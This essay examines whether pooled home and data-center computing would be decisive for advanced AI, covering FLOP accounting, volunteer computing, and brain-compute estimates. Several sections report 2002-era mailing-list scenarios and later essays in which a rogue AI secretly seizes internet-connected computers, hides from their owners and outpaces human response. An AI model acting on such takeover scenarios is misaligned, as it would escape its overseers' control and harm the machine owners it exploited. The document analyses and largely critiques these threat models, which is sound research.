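# Is distributed computing power the decisive resource for advanced AI?

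## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Distributed computing is the use of many separate computers on one task. Since the late 1990s scientists have done this over the internet with home computers whose owners lend spare processing time. SETI@home searched radio-telescope recordings for signals from other civilizations, and Folding@home simulates how proteins move. At its peak in 2020 Folding@home had more than 280,000 graphics chips and 4.8 million processor cores at work, according to its *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!* The question is whether using millions of ordinary computers like these would make an AI powerful, or whether something else is in shorter supply, such as good algorithms, training data or fast connections between the machines. This question dates back to at least January 2002, when Bradbury (2002) warned in *Singularity and AIs*, a message to the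 Extropians mailing list, that someone might sneak self-evolving AI code into SETI@home and Folding@home.

### Amounts and speeds

Our World in Data's *artificial intelligence training computation* (2025) defines a FLOP, or floating-point operation, as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of decimal numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work, as kilometres measure distance, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures speed. The usual abbreviations are easy to confuse. For example, *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019), which describes the software behind most volunteer computing projects, uses "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the speed.

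SETI@home gives an example of both. According to distributedcomputing.info's *Internet-based Distributed Computing Projects*, on 26 September 2001 the project reached a total of 10²¹ FLOP while running at an average of 71 teraFLOP/s, or 71 trillion operations a second. The total counts all the computing volunteers' machines had done since the project began. At 71 teraFLOP/s, that work would take about 163 days. The fastest single computer of the time, IBM's ASCI White, ran at 12.3 teraFLOP/s and would have needed just over two and a half years.

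Researchers also measure amounts of computation in units built from speeds. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measures training in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the work done in 24 hours at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. SETI@home's total is roughly 12 petaFLOP/s-days. The distinction between speed and amount matters for arguments about AI because estimates of what a human brain does are given as speeds, while the size of a training run is an amount, so comparing them requires a length of time.

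### What it costs to train a model and to run one

A language model is a neural network. Trained networks of the same design differ in their parameters (also called weights), the numbers by which the computer multiplies its input. Training sets those numbers. The computer processes a batch of text, predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), measures the error, and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this with further batches, often hundreds of thousands of times. Inference is the use of the finished model. The parameters stay fixed, and the computer generates output one token at a time.

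Simple counting gives the cost of each. Passing one token through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a network with N parameters costs about 2N FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error. This costs about twice as much as the forward pass, as *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, explains, because the computer has to calculate gradients (the directions and sizes of the corrections) for both the weights and the inputs of each layer. Two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass make six:

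- Training: about 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Generating one token: about 2 × active parameters

Kaplan and colleagues set out this count for the transformer, the network design behind current language models. The research organization Epoch AI uses the same rule when developers do not publish their own figures, according to its methods guide, *Estimation*.

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on one trillion tokens, both illustrative round numbers, takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. That is 48 times everything SETI@home had computed by September 2001. Generating one token with the trained model takes 2 × (8 × 10⁹) = 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. A home computer that sustained one teraFLOP/s could do enough arithmetic for about 60 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. The same computer would need about 1,500 years for the training run.

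The second rule counts "active" parameters because some models, called mixture-of-experts models, send each token through only part of the network. If such a model has 100 billion parameters and uses 10 billion of them for each token, processing a token takes 20 billion FLOP. The machine still has to keep all 100 billion parameters available, since the next token may need different ones.

Both rules leave out most of the computation for attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in the text. This computation grows with the length of the text. In the training run that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, attention made up about 2% of the total computation. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives a fuller count of 5.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per training token for a model of 8.03 billion parameters on texts of 8,192 tokens, about a fifth more than the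 simple rule gives. An error of that size is tolerable in a debate where estimates often differ by factors of a thousand.

Memory is a separate requirement, and for home computers often the harder one to meet. The space a model needs, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. *Computational Foundations* calculates that LLaMA-65B, which has 65 billion parameters, takes 130 gigabytes at 16 bits, while Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, holds 80. The 8-billion-parameter model above takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits. Rounding its parameters to 4 bits reduces that to 4 gigabytes, with some loss of precision. The devices in volunteer projects averaged 11.4 gigabytes of memory when Anderson described them. Training needs considerably more memory than inference, because the machine has to store the gradients and other running values alongside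 the parameters.

### Why peak speed overstates useful speed

The speed on a chip's data sheet is a peak that assumes every arithmetic unit is busy in every cycle. Real programs run slower, and engineers measure how close they come to the peak as utilization, which *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) defines as the FLOP/s that go into the model's own computation divided by the peak FLOP/s of all the chips. Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30–50% and attributes the gap to slow memory and network delays, among other things. Its example is ImageGPT, a 2020 image model whose developers reported about 2,500 days of work on a V100, an older Nvidia chip. At the V100's peak of 125 teraFLOP/s, that would be 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, but Epoch AI assumes 30% utilization and estimates 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

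Newer chips also run well below their peak speed. The Beam model's developers got 21% of the peak 2,250 teraFLOP/s per chip in steady running, and 18% once they included the time lost in warming up after restarts. Some advertised speeds are also higher than a chip can reach in ordinary calculation, even at full utilization. Nvidia quotes 360 petaFLOP/s for a rack of 72 of its GB200 chips, but that "sparse" figure applies when the chip can skip part of the arithmetic. For ordinary dense calculation the speed is half that, or 2.5 petaFLOP/s per chip, as *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* notes. At 40% utilization, such a chip therefore runs at a fifth of its advertised speed.

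Operating software may also show a chip as in use when the model's computation has slowed because the program is spending its time moving data between memory and processor. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) makes this point about training in data centers, and it applies with more force to home machines. The combined peak speed of the world's personal computers is an upper limit, and their useful speed depends heavily on the task.

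### Independent pieces and constant exchange

Home internet links are slow, and home computers go on and off without notice, so the organizers of volunteer projects pick work that tolerates both. As Anderson describes it, the computer's owner installs a program, the client, which contacts the project's server from time to time and downloads a job, or work unit. Each job consists of a program and some input files. The client runs the job at the lowest priority, so that the owner hardly notices, then uploads the output and downloads another job. Anderson recommends jobs of about an hour, but the deadline can be several weeks if the results aren't urgent. If a result misses its deadline, the server sends the same job to another machine.

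Strangers own these machines, and some results are wrong because a machine is faulty or its owner deliberately falsified them. The software can guard against this by running each job on two unrelated computers and accepting the result only if both answers match. That halves the useful capacity, although projects can relax the check for machines with a good record.

SETI@home's task suited the arrangement very well. *SETI@home* (2025) describes a work unit as 107 seconds of telescope data from a narrow band of frequencies. The home computer analysed this data repeatedly, correcting for as many as 123,000 possible rates of frequency drift, and sent back a list of possible signals. Its results didn't affect how any other computer should analyse its own data. Programmers call a task embarrassingly parallel when it splits into pieces that need almost no communication with each other. Another example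 is code-breaking by trying every key, which *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) gives as an example of what volunteer computing does best. An article in CERN Courier adds that each piece must involve a lot of computation for the data it needs, since otherwise sending the data may cost more than doing the work centrally.

Folding@home's work is only partly parallel. A protein simulation moves forward in time, and each work unit starts from the result of the one before, so the server cannot create the next unit until a volunteer returns that result. Folding@home sets deadlines of a few days to several weeks to keep these chains of work units moving. More volunteers let the project run more chains at once, but do not speed up any single chain.

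Ordinary training of a large model fits much worse. Each step changes the parameters, and the next step has to start from the new values. When many chips split a step's batch between them, they have to combine their corrections before any can continue. Kaplan and colleagues trained most of their models for 250,000 steps. If each step were an hour-long job on home computers, the run would take more than 28 years, however many people joined. Data traffic would also be heavy, since one full set of corrections for the 8-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, is 16 gigabytes.

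Even inside a data center, the connections between machines matter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a training job on a cluster of 512 chips can run two to three times slower if the scheduling software assigns machines at random instead of keeping them close together, and it attributes the slowdown to network congestion. Engineers can change the training method so that machines exchange corrections less often, though it takes experiments to find out how far they can reduce these exchanges. But a pool of home computers is still a different resource from a data center with the same total FLOP/s.

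### Three meanings of "decisive"

People who call computing power decisive for AI may mean that it is necessary, so that no software, however clever, could produce an advanced AI without some minimum amount of it. They may mean that it is sufficient, so that enough of it would produce an advanced AI without any new ideas. Or they may mean that it is binding, so that a little more of it now would help more than a little more of anything else.

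The parties to this debate often argue about different claims. Bostrom held that hardware was necessary, since AI research could not have succeeded in the 1970s and 1980s on machines that weak. He denied that it was sufficient, writing in the same paper that superintelligence "requires software as well as hardware". Leitl (2002), in *Re: Singularity and AIs*, similarly replied to Bradbury that even if we knew how much biological performance a given computer could match, it would not follow that anyone could write the code. Samantha Atkins, whom Leitl quoted a day later, called software the most significant technological bottleneck, which is a claim about what limits progress. These claims can all be true, and they leave much of Bradbury's worry unanswered, because he was asking what AI code could do with other people's machines once somebody had written it.

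Only the claim about which resource is the constraint depends on the date. Kaplan and colleagues measured something close to this for language models, and found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly with more parameters, more data or more computation, but only while the other two are not limiting it. With ample data and computation, doubling the parameters reduced their measure of error by about 5%. With the data fixed, each further increase in parameters reduced error by less, and by their estimate a model eight times larger needed about five times as much data to avoid a penalty. Later researchers put the need for data higher. A laboratory that has run out of text therefore gains little from extra chips, even though it could not train anything without chips, and once it finds more text, chips may become the constraint again. Even if Atkins was right about software in 2002, that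 is little evidence about the constraint in 2026.

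## The view that pooled computers could make an AI powerful

The people who thought an AI might draw its power from other people's computers seldom set out their reasoning step by step. Pieced together from their messages and papers, the argument runs:

1. Much of the world's computing power sits idle on privately owned machines.
2. An AI, or a person who controls one, can reach those machines over the internet and use them.
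3. An AI's power grows with the computing power it commands.
4. So an AI that reached the idle machines could grow faster than people could respond.

The conclusion also depends on conditions that the three claims above don't state. All three claims could hold for an AI that improved by only a few percent each time its hardware doubled, which would leave people plenty of time to respond. The AI must therefore improve steeply as it adds hardware, and it must gather machines quickly or quietly enough that their owners don't switch them off. Computing power spread over slow links must be nearly as useful as the same power in one room. Someone must also have already written an AI worth running. Most objectors accept that idle machines exist and that software can reach them, but dispute these further conditions.

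### From volunteer projects to a runaway AI

In 1998 Bostrom considered volunteer computing as a source of hardware for AI, but he did not suggest that an AI might seize it. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 teraops, or 1.5 trillion operations a second, and the US government had ordered a 3-teraops machine for $94 million. One project hoped to get 10 teraops from 100,000 volunteers who would install a screen saver. Bostrom expected brain simulations to be fairly easy to split between machines, and thought that huge ones might someday run over the internet. In his forecast, however, he took the 1.5-teraops machine as the best then available, and counted volunteer computing only as one more reason to expect Moore's law, the doubling of computer performance every year or two, to continue.

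The same paper gives a reason to think an AI's power grows with its hardware. Once a human-level AI existed, Bostrom argued, doubling the speed of its processors would make it think twice as fast without any new software. A few more doublings would produce what he called weak superintelligence, a mind with human abilities but far greater speed. This reasoning applies to faster processors, but pooling home computers only adds more processors of the same speed.

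The idea of a runaway AI came up on the Extropians list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. Dan Clemmensen, a member, had predicted in 1996 that the singularity, a burst of runaway progress driven by superhuman intelligence, would come within ten years. In January 2002 he defended that guess in a message that Bradbury quoted and answered. Clemmensen argued that the world's computers already formed a rich "substrate", and that the richer it became, the smaller the breakthrough needed to create a superintelligence. One person or a small group might then create one without warning.

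Bradbury agreed that better hardware reduces the size of the breakthrough needed, and expected small groups to have computers equal to a human brain by 2010–2015. But he thought an AI on Blue Gene, a supercomputer IBM was then building, would be limited to one roomful of hardware. Clever algorithms might make it ten or a hundred times more effective, but after that it would depend on people to supply more machines. The only smooth way past this limit that he could imagine was for the AI to spread over the web and take over underused computers. He therefore warned about SETI@home and Folding@home, whose users had already agreed to run outside code. He also imagined a political or religious movement whose supporters would knowingly lend their computers to an AI built for its cause. He suggested that the Extropy Institute, the organization behind the list, raise the danger with distributed computing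 developers.

He had doubts about his own scenario. If each machine held only a fraction of a brain's capacity, he thought low bandwidth between them would be "a strong barrier", and he didn't think the plan would work until fast connections reached a large share of the world's computers. Owners who realized what was happening might disconnect, so the AI would have to operate under severe constraints to stay hidden. Even control of every computer on the internet would only raise the limit on the AI's growth, because growing further would require new hardware.

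Clemmensen, replying later the same day, guessed that more than 100 million computers were open to takeover, and proposed a massively parallel program that needed little communication between them. If he was right, an AI that started with 1,000 machines and kept doubling its share would approach the limit after about 17 doublings, a very large gain that it could make only once.

Clemmensen also addressed the problem of owners who disconnect. Another member, Jeff Davis, had suggested that an AI could keep owners content by making their computers run better. Clemmensen replied that he had thought of asking permission, or of offering improved software in return, but he expected nobody to begin a takeover until it was likely to succeed quickly. By then, he wrote, the superintelligence would make the decision. This answer assumes that the AI becomes powerful before the owners can act, which is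 what the argument is meant to establish.

### Kazaa and the price of a million computers

Two months later a real company seemed to show how easily someone could acquire the machines. People were downloading Kazaa, a program for swapping music and other files directly between users' computers, about 2 million times a week, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. In *Stealth P2P network hides inside Kazaa*, Borland (2002) reported on 1 April that Brilliant Digital Entertainment, a Californian advertising technology company, had attached its own software to millions of Kazaa downloads. The company had just told US regulators in a filing that this software could turn every computer running Kazaa into part of a new network, Altnet. Brilliant Digital planned to use the machines to store and distribute advertising and music, or to lend their spare processing power to other companies.

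Bradbury (2002), in *SECURITY: Kaaza*, told the Extropians that the software's license gave Brilliant Digital "the right to access and use the unused computing power and storage space" on the computer of anyone who installed it, without payment. He thought this showed how a private company, acting only in its own interest, could spread the means of developing a rogue AI. Somebody who broke into the company's communications with its software could use millions of computers.

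The next day Bradbury worked out what it would cost to get the same access by buying the company:

- Price of the company: 16.2 million shares × $0.35 = $5.67 million
- Value of the machines: 1 million computers × $1,000 = $1 billion

On these figures, a buyer would pay just over half a cent per dollar of hardware. Bradbury said he knew people who could easily spend $6 million and might like the idea of an obedient AI that would remake the world as they wished.

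His count of the machines was cautious. Cochrane (2002), in *KaZaA users brace for hijack*, reported that Kazaa had 20 million users. The Los Angeles Business Journal, in *Stealth Software Is Deemed Less Than Brilliant*, reported that Kevin Bermeister, who founded Brilliant Digital, believed people had downloaded its software with Kazaa more than 40 million times. One computer can account for several of those downloads.

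The valuation is much weaker, because $1,000 buys a whole computer for use at any hour, while the license covered only capacity that the owner wasn't using. The low share price also counts against him. Investors could read the same filing, and they valued the entire company, including its rights over all those machines, at less than $6 million. Perhaps they overlooked a bargain, but they may have judged that spare time on strangers' computers would be hard to sell. Their valuation would not have accounted for what a rogue AI could do with that time.

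A buyer of the company would not have acquired the machines outright, either. IT World Canada reported that Bermeister promised "full disclosure" before activation and a window in which owners could opt in. The license also let owners refuse access when somebody else started using their computer. Some were already avoiding the software. Cochrane mentions Kazaa Lite, an unofficial version without Altnet, and Kazaa's owner, Sharman Networks, was pursuing the people who made and used it.

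Leitl thought the discussion of Altnet missed the point, because internet security was so poor that a small, moderately competent group could take over most networked computers without any bundled program. Security specialists shared some of this alarm. Nicholas Weaver, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Cochrane quoted, wrote that an attacker with 100,000 machines was a major force on the internet and that one with a million was "currently unstoppable". Weaver was writing about attacks on other computers, which don't require intelligent software. His warning supports the claim that somebody could gather the machines, but it doesn't establish how much an AI would gain from them.

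In May a worm spread through Kazaa. Bradbury first said that the list would be in serious trouble if the worm had been an "amoral seed AI", meaning a program able to improve itself. He added that nobody knew whether the internet's bandwidth could support an AI beyond human level. Atkins answered that a simple worm was a long way from such an AI, and asked whether anybody had the skill to write one. After reading the details, Bradbury called the worm less serious than he had feared. It had not broken into the code that ran the network, and it infected only people who opened the file.

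Bermeister had said that Altnet's future, if it had one, lay in selling unused computing capacity to laboratories and others who needed it. GlobeNewswire's press release *"Songs For Life" Now Available on Kazaa* (January 2004) described Altnet as a distributor of digital media with an estimated 70 million users and did not mention computing power. A company's description of itself in a music announcement is thin evidence, but it suggests that distributed computing had not become Altnet's main business.

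### The dispute over slow connections

Atkins accepted that the computers existed and that software could reach them. But she wrote in April 2002 that several million machines were not particularly frightening without a workable plan for building an AI and with such long message delays between them. When Leitl dismissed this, Atkins asked him for a coherent plan. She allowed that a very good team with a well-designed AI might do something with the network, but said the delays would keep the result from being impressive.

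Leitl replied that much of the work of creating an AI is embarrassingly parallel, meaning it can be split into parts that run independently. He added that Folding@home's machines already computed for about a day between brief connections. He planned to evolve an AI by generating many variants of a simple artificial nervous system, testing each on tasks such as moving through a simulated space or understanding speech, keeping the better ones, and varying them again. Each home computer could test its own candidates without communicating with the others.

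His second reply concerned an AI spread over many machines. Suppose its artificial neurons form a three-dimensional grid, each connected only to its nearest neighbors, and each computer simulates one cube of the grid. A cube with n neurons along each edge contains n³ neurons, but only 6n² connections cross its faces and have to use the internet. With 10 neurons along each edge, the computer simulates 1,000 neurons and handles 600 outside connections. With 100, it simulates a million neurons and handles 60,000 outside connections. More powerful home computers can simulate larger cubes, so they need less communication for each unit of work.

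Finally, networks were improving. In 2002, about 6 million American computers had cable modems, which ran at up to 40 kilobytes a second. Leitl expected connections of 10 gigabits a second to appear within a decade, first in the main trunks of the internet.

These replies are good, but they do not cover the whole objection. Thousands of candidate designs can be tested independently on separate machines, but running a single successful design across thousands of machines would require them to communicate. Even the search requires collecting the results of one generation before starting the next. The saving in traffic depends on neurons connecting mostly to their neighbors, and a network with many long-distance connections would lose most of it. Leitl said that it was less clear what to do after the early rounds of breeding. When Atkins said that spare capacity wasn't sufficient to create a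 superintelligence, Leitl answered that he didn't know whether it was. He thought people were "currently very probably safe", and that a superintelligence would take a very large engineering effort and would not appear spontaneously. But he thought the danger would grow with the hardware, so he considered it worthwhile to secure computers against takeover.

Later that month, list members discussed an AI that could run across home computers, but only very slowly. One member pointed out that a hidden program would still get most of the processor time, so interruptions by other programs would matter much less than network delays. Atkins argued that an AI thinking 1,000 times slower than a human could not act fast enough to escape detection. At that speed, a day of human thought would take the AI almost three years. Mike Linksvayer replied that nobody had any experience of detecting rogue AIs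 or was even watching for them, and that a slow AI could gradually move its work to faster machines with better connections. But an AI that needs years to gather speed can hardly outpace every human response, so his argument no longer supports the original conclusion and depends on people failing to look.

By 2011 and 2012, people discussing the idea on internet forums had faster home computers in mind, and some no longer assumed that one AI had to be spread over many of them. In one scenario, a single gaming PC could run a complete AI. The AI would copy itself to millions of players' machines, perhaps openly as a character in a game, and the copies would work together through messages, much like remote colleagues in a company. Slow connections would then matter far less. But this version assumes an AI so efficient that it fits on a home computer. Critics asked why a group of such AIs should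 be more dangerous than a large human organization if it worked about as well, and they doubted that players would put up with it. Others replied that many people had donated spare processor time to volunteer projects, and that a clever AI could presumably attract them even more effectively.

### Sudden gains and hardware overhang

Even if pooled machines work well together, the AI has to gain enough from them to outpace its makers. Yudkowsky (2008) described a hypothetical case in *Hard takeoff*, an essay on how an AI might improve itself very rapidly. An AI on a cluster of a thousand processors is improving its own design, but the changes it plans would take another fifty years. It then takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet, which Yudkowsky called "eating the Internet", or rents a great deal of computing power. He guessed that 10,000 times as much computing power might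 make an AI of middling design improve only ten times faster, which would still cut the fifty years to five.

If 10,000 times the hardware brings a tenfold gain, the rate of improvement rises as the fourth root of computing power, and each doubling adds about 19%. This is a poor return, so Yudkowsky's argument depends on the further claim that each improvement the AI makes now runs on 10,000 times as much hardware and is therefore more likely to lead to another. He compared this to a pile of uranium, in which adding more of the same material can start a chain reaction. Whether the AI's improvements would feed on each other in this way is a matter of judgment, and he declined to make numerical predictions.

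Yudkowsky did not believe that hardware could make up for a bad design. He wrote that he would not fear Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, even on a computer the size of the Moon. He also argued that four chimpanzees do not equal one human, and that a thousand scientists who talk to each other do not equal one mind that has read everything they have. He meant this as a reason to expect a lot from one large AI, but it is also a reason to expect less from a pool of home computers, because slow connections would make them more like the thousand scientists.

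Other writers reached a similar conclusion about sudden change by considering when hardware and software are developed. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software is developed. Suppose that a computer able to run one human-level AI costs $1 million today and that its price halves every two years. If the software arrives in twenty years, the computer will cost about $1,000, so $1 million will buy enough computers to run about a thousand AIs instead of one. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* adds that an overhang could also result from a new algorithm that uses existing computers so much more efficiently that AIs need only a small fraction of them.

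*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from a common forecast that cheap computers as powerful as a human brain would soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg (2010), summarizing their talk on the paper in *Why early singularities are softer*, wrote that the weak step was the one from cheap hardware to AI. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence, and better software often seemed to bring bigger jumps than better hardware. He and Shulman also asked what would follow if software was the obstacle. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will use about as much computing power as its makers can afford, leaving little for extra copies, and its growth will have to wait for new machines. If software is the limit, hardware will keep improving while researchers search for the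 missing ideas, so when they find them, the AI can immediately run faster or in many copies.

Atkins's objection that nobody knows how to write an AI is a good reason to doubt that Kazaa was dangerous in 2002. But if the software takes decades and hardware keeps improving, far more machines will be available to run it. Sandberg concluded that people who are pessimistic about software should expect AI to arrive late and then advance very suddenly, leaving little time to prepare.

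Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped write Kazaa and Skype, combined this idea with Bradbury's. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes him as saying that the first AI would probably find itself on a computer far faster than it needed, and would also find "an Internet worth of computers to take over". In *Why we need friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) wrote that AIs copied across the existing hardware could quickly outnumber people.

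An overhang can also consist entirely of machines in data centers, which an AI's owners could legally use or rent. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the computers used to train an AI become available once training ends and can then run many copies of it. If the developer already has the hardware, the AI has less need for idle machines elsewhere, and people cannot stop it by disconnecting their home computers.

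Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) used hardware overhang in a wider case for rapid progress. In that book, an AI's rate of improvement equals the effort applied to improving it, divided by how strongly the system resists improvement. Plenty of cheap hardware lowers the resistance, because buying more computers is easier than finding new ideas. In *Superintelligence 6*, members of an online reading group questioned whether the cheap hardware would still be unused. If more computers help an AI and cost little, its makers should have bought them while it was still below human level. One reader suggested that an AI might suddenly become able to use resources that had been useless to it before, but conceded that the sudden change would then need explaining. Another possibility was that a human-level AI could earn or steal money for more hardware. The same reader thought this would matter for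 nine people in a basement but much less for a large government project.

The objection carries more weight when developers already spend heavily on hardware, and less when the decisive algorithm comes from a small group. Its weight also depends on which kind of compute overhang people mean. A commenter on *Taboo “compute overhang”* proposed separate names for unused computing power that could help create an AI of general human ability and unused computing power that such an AI could exploit once it exists. Training on the largest computers developers can afford reduces the first kind but may increase the second, since those computers remain available afterwards.

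Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, estimated how much computing power an AI would gain by taking every computer in the world. She put the total at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s or more and assumed that an AI could use hardware as efficiently as the human brain does. Published estimates of the brain's computing power differ by about twelve orders of magnitude, with a median of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At the median, the world's hardware could run roughly 100 to 1,000 human-level minds. Even the lowest estimate for the brain gave fewer than 100 million minds, or about 1% of the world's population.

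At the median estimate, taking over the world's computers in 2016 would have given an AI about as many additional minds as a company gets by spending a few hundred million dollars a year on wages. Grace thought this would be remarkable but would not overwhelm everything else in the world. She assumed that the stock of hardware would grow by 25% a year, which would turn a thousand minds in 2016 into about 70 million by 2066. She warned that the whole calculation was sketchy. An AI that used hardware more efficiently than the brain would get more minds from the same machines. But her total includes computers that are already busy, so an AI that took only the idle ones would get fewer.

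## The view that the available hardware falls far short

Grace assumed that an AI could use computer hardware as efficiently as a brain does. In January 2002 Leitl had argued that ordinary computers come nowhere near that efficiency. When Atkins called software the main obstacle to the singularity, Leitl replied "don't assume hardware is a given" and described a case in which hardware was the obstacle.

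### Leitl's case against the home computer

Leitl expected the technologies behind a singularity to include automated factories, with machines that build things without supervision. Such a machine has to see what it is doing, decide and react within about 20 milliseconds, and a pair of cameras gives it roughly two million pixels to process each time. Leitl assumed that a current processor performs 2 billion operations a second, which allows 40 million in each 20-millisecond cycle, or 20 per pixel. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated that detecting a single edge or movement in a video image takes about 100 instructions. On those figures, the processor can't finish even the first stage of vision in time. Leitl added that the machine must never lose track of its work, because one load of silicon wafers in a chip factory is worth $20 million.

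Even 20 operations per pixel is optimistic, because the data must first reach the processor. A day earlier, Leitl had named memory access as the first bottleneck, meaning both the delay before distant data arrive and the amount that can arrive each second. A home computer stores data in one set of chips and processes them in another, whereas in the brain the connections between neurons both store information and help process it.

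Leitl also complained that a processor's circuits are fixed. This was a problem for his plan to breed AI programs, because a random change to ordinary machine code usually breaks it. The plan therefore needed an emulator, a program that imitates a machine whose code tolerates such changes, and Leitl thought this could easily make the programs run a hundred times slower. A processor rated at 2 billion operations a second would then do the useful work of one rated at 20 million.

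His point about memory has held up well. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) reports that arithmetic speed is often not what limits AI programs and brain models. Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths that his large brain simulation needed, so the program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

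The hundredfold loss from emulation applies more narrowly, to programs bred by mutation. Neural network training avoids it because training consists mostly of multiplications and additions, which ordinary processors do well. The 20-millisecond deadline matters for machines that act in the physical world, but an AI writing code or making plans could take longer over each step.

Leitl didn't expect the shortage to be permanent. Chips kept gaining transistors and switching speed, and he thought arranging the transistors better would turn these gains into real performance. But when Bradbury predicted that small groups would own brain-equivalent computers by 2010–2015, Leitl called him "waaay too optimistic". Leitl gave no figure of his own for the brain's computing power, so it is hard to say how far the hardware fell short.

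### What a human brain does in a second

Moravec got his figure from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood it well and had programmed robots to do a similar job. His calculation has three steps:

1. The retina checks about a million points of an image for edges and movement, ten times a second. That makes 10⁷ detections a second.
2. A computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions a second.
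3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The last step is the weakest, since it assumes that every part of the brain does as much work for its size as the retina. Moravec counted 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, so scaling by neuron count would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000 and put the brain at 10¹². In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalled an earlier estimate that did scale by neuron count and came to 10¹³.

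Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ instructions a second allows 1,000 for each neuron. He admitted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His figure assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, and nobody knew how to write such programs for most of the brain. He also saw no reason to tie up a supercomputer costing tens of millions of dollars to make one artificial human when millions of people were available, so he expected AI research to wait for cheaper computers.

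Bostrom counted the brain's signals instead. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections between neurons) each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits a second. Counting each bit as one operation, he rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought the true requirement could not be much higher but might be far lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise, and a computer would not need this redundancy. He therefore used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as his lower figure. If the exact timing of signals matters, a simulation needs finer time steps and about ten times as many operations, but Bostrom judged that his other inputs were high enough to offset most of that increase.

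Bradbury's 1999 estimate was much lower. He assumed that the 20 billion neurons of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that is unusually large in humans, each fire 10 to 100 times a second, and calculated a total of 10¹¹–10¹² operations a second. This counts one operation per firing and leaves out the thousands of synapses that each firing reaches. On his higher figure, 500 home computers at 2 billion operations a second would match a human neocortex, which may help explain why he took idle home computers seriously.

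Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways of making the estimate. One is to estimate the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance, as Bostrom's count tries to do. Carlsmith found estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s from this method plausible. He gave less weight to Moravec's method of scaling up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and nobody knows exactly what larger parts such as the visual cortex are doing. He also looked briefly at estimates based on the brain's internal communication, but had not checked them.

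Carlsmith's remaining method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not think this argument was conclusive, but several of the experts he consulted were confident in it.

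He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary below 10%. The two figures differ by a factor of a million. The experts he consulted disagreed partly because some trusted simple models of neurons until evidence showed that more detail was needed, while others assumed that the detail mattered until somebody showed otherwise. There is little evidence to settle this. Biologists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when he wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations.

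Carlsmith also assumed that the computer has enough memory, and can move data fast enough, to use all its processing power. His figures therefore do not count against Leitl's objection about memory.

If these estimates are roughly right, hardware fast enough to run a human-level mind has existed for some time. IBM's ASCI White had passed Moravec's older figure of 10¹³ by 2001. When Carlsmith wrote, a $10,000 graphics chip reached about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at 4 × 10¹⁷, exceeded Bostrom's upper figure. Neither had software that could do everything a human brain does.

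### Running a mind and producing one

All of these figures estimate the speed needed to run a finished mind, and they leave out the computation needed to train it. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with ResNet-152, a program that recognizes objects in pictures. It uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much.

In 1998, Moravec imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, learning from large sets of examples under human supervision. The factory would then copy the results into any number of cheaper machines, so robots, unlike animals, would not have to learn individually.

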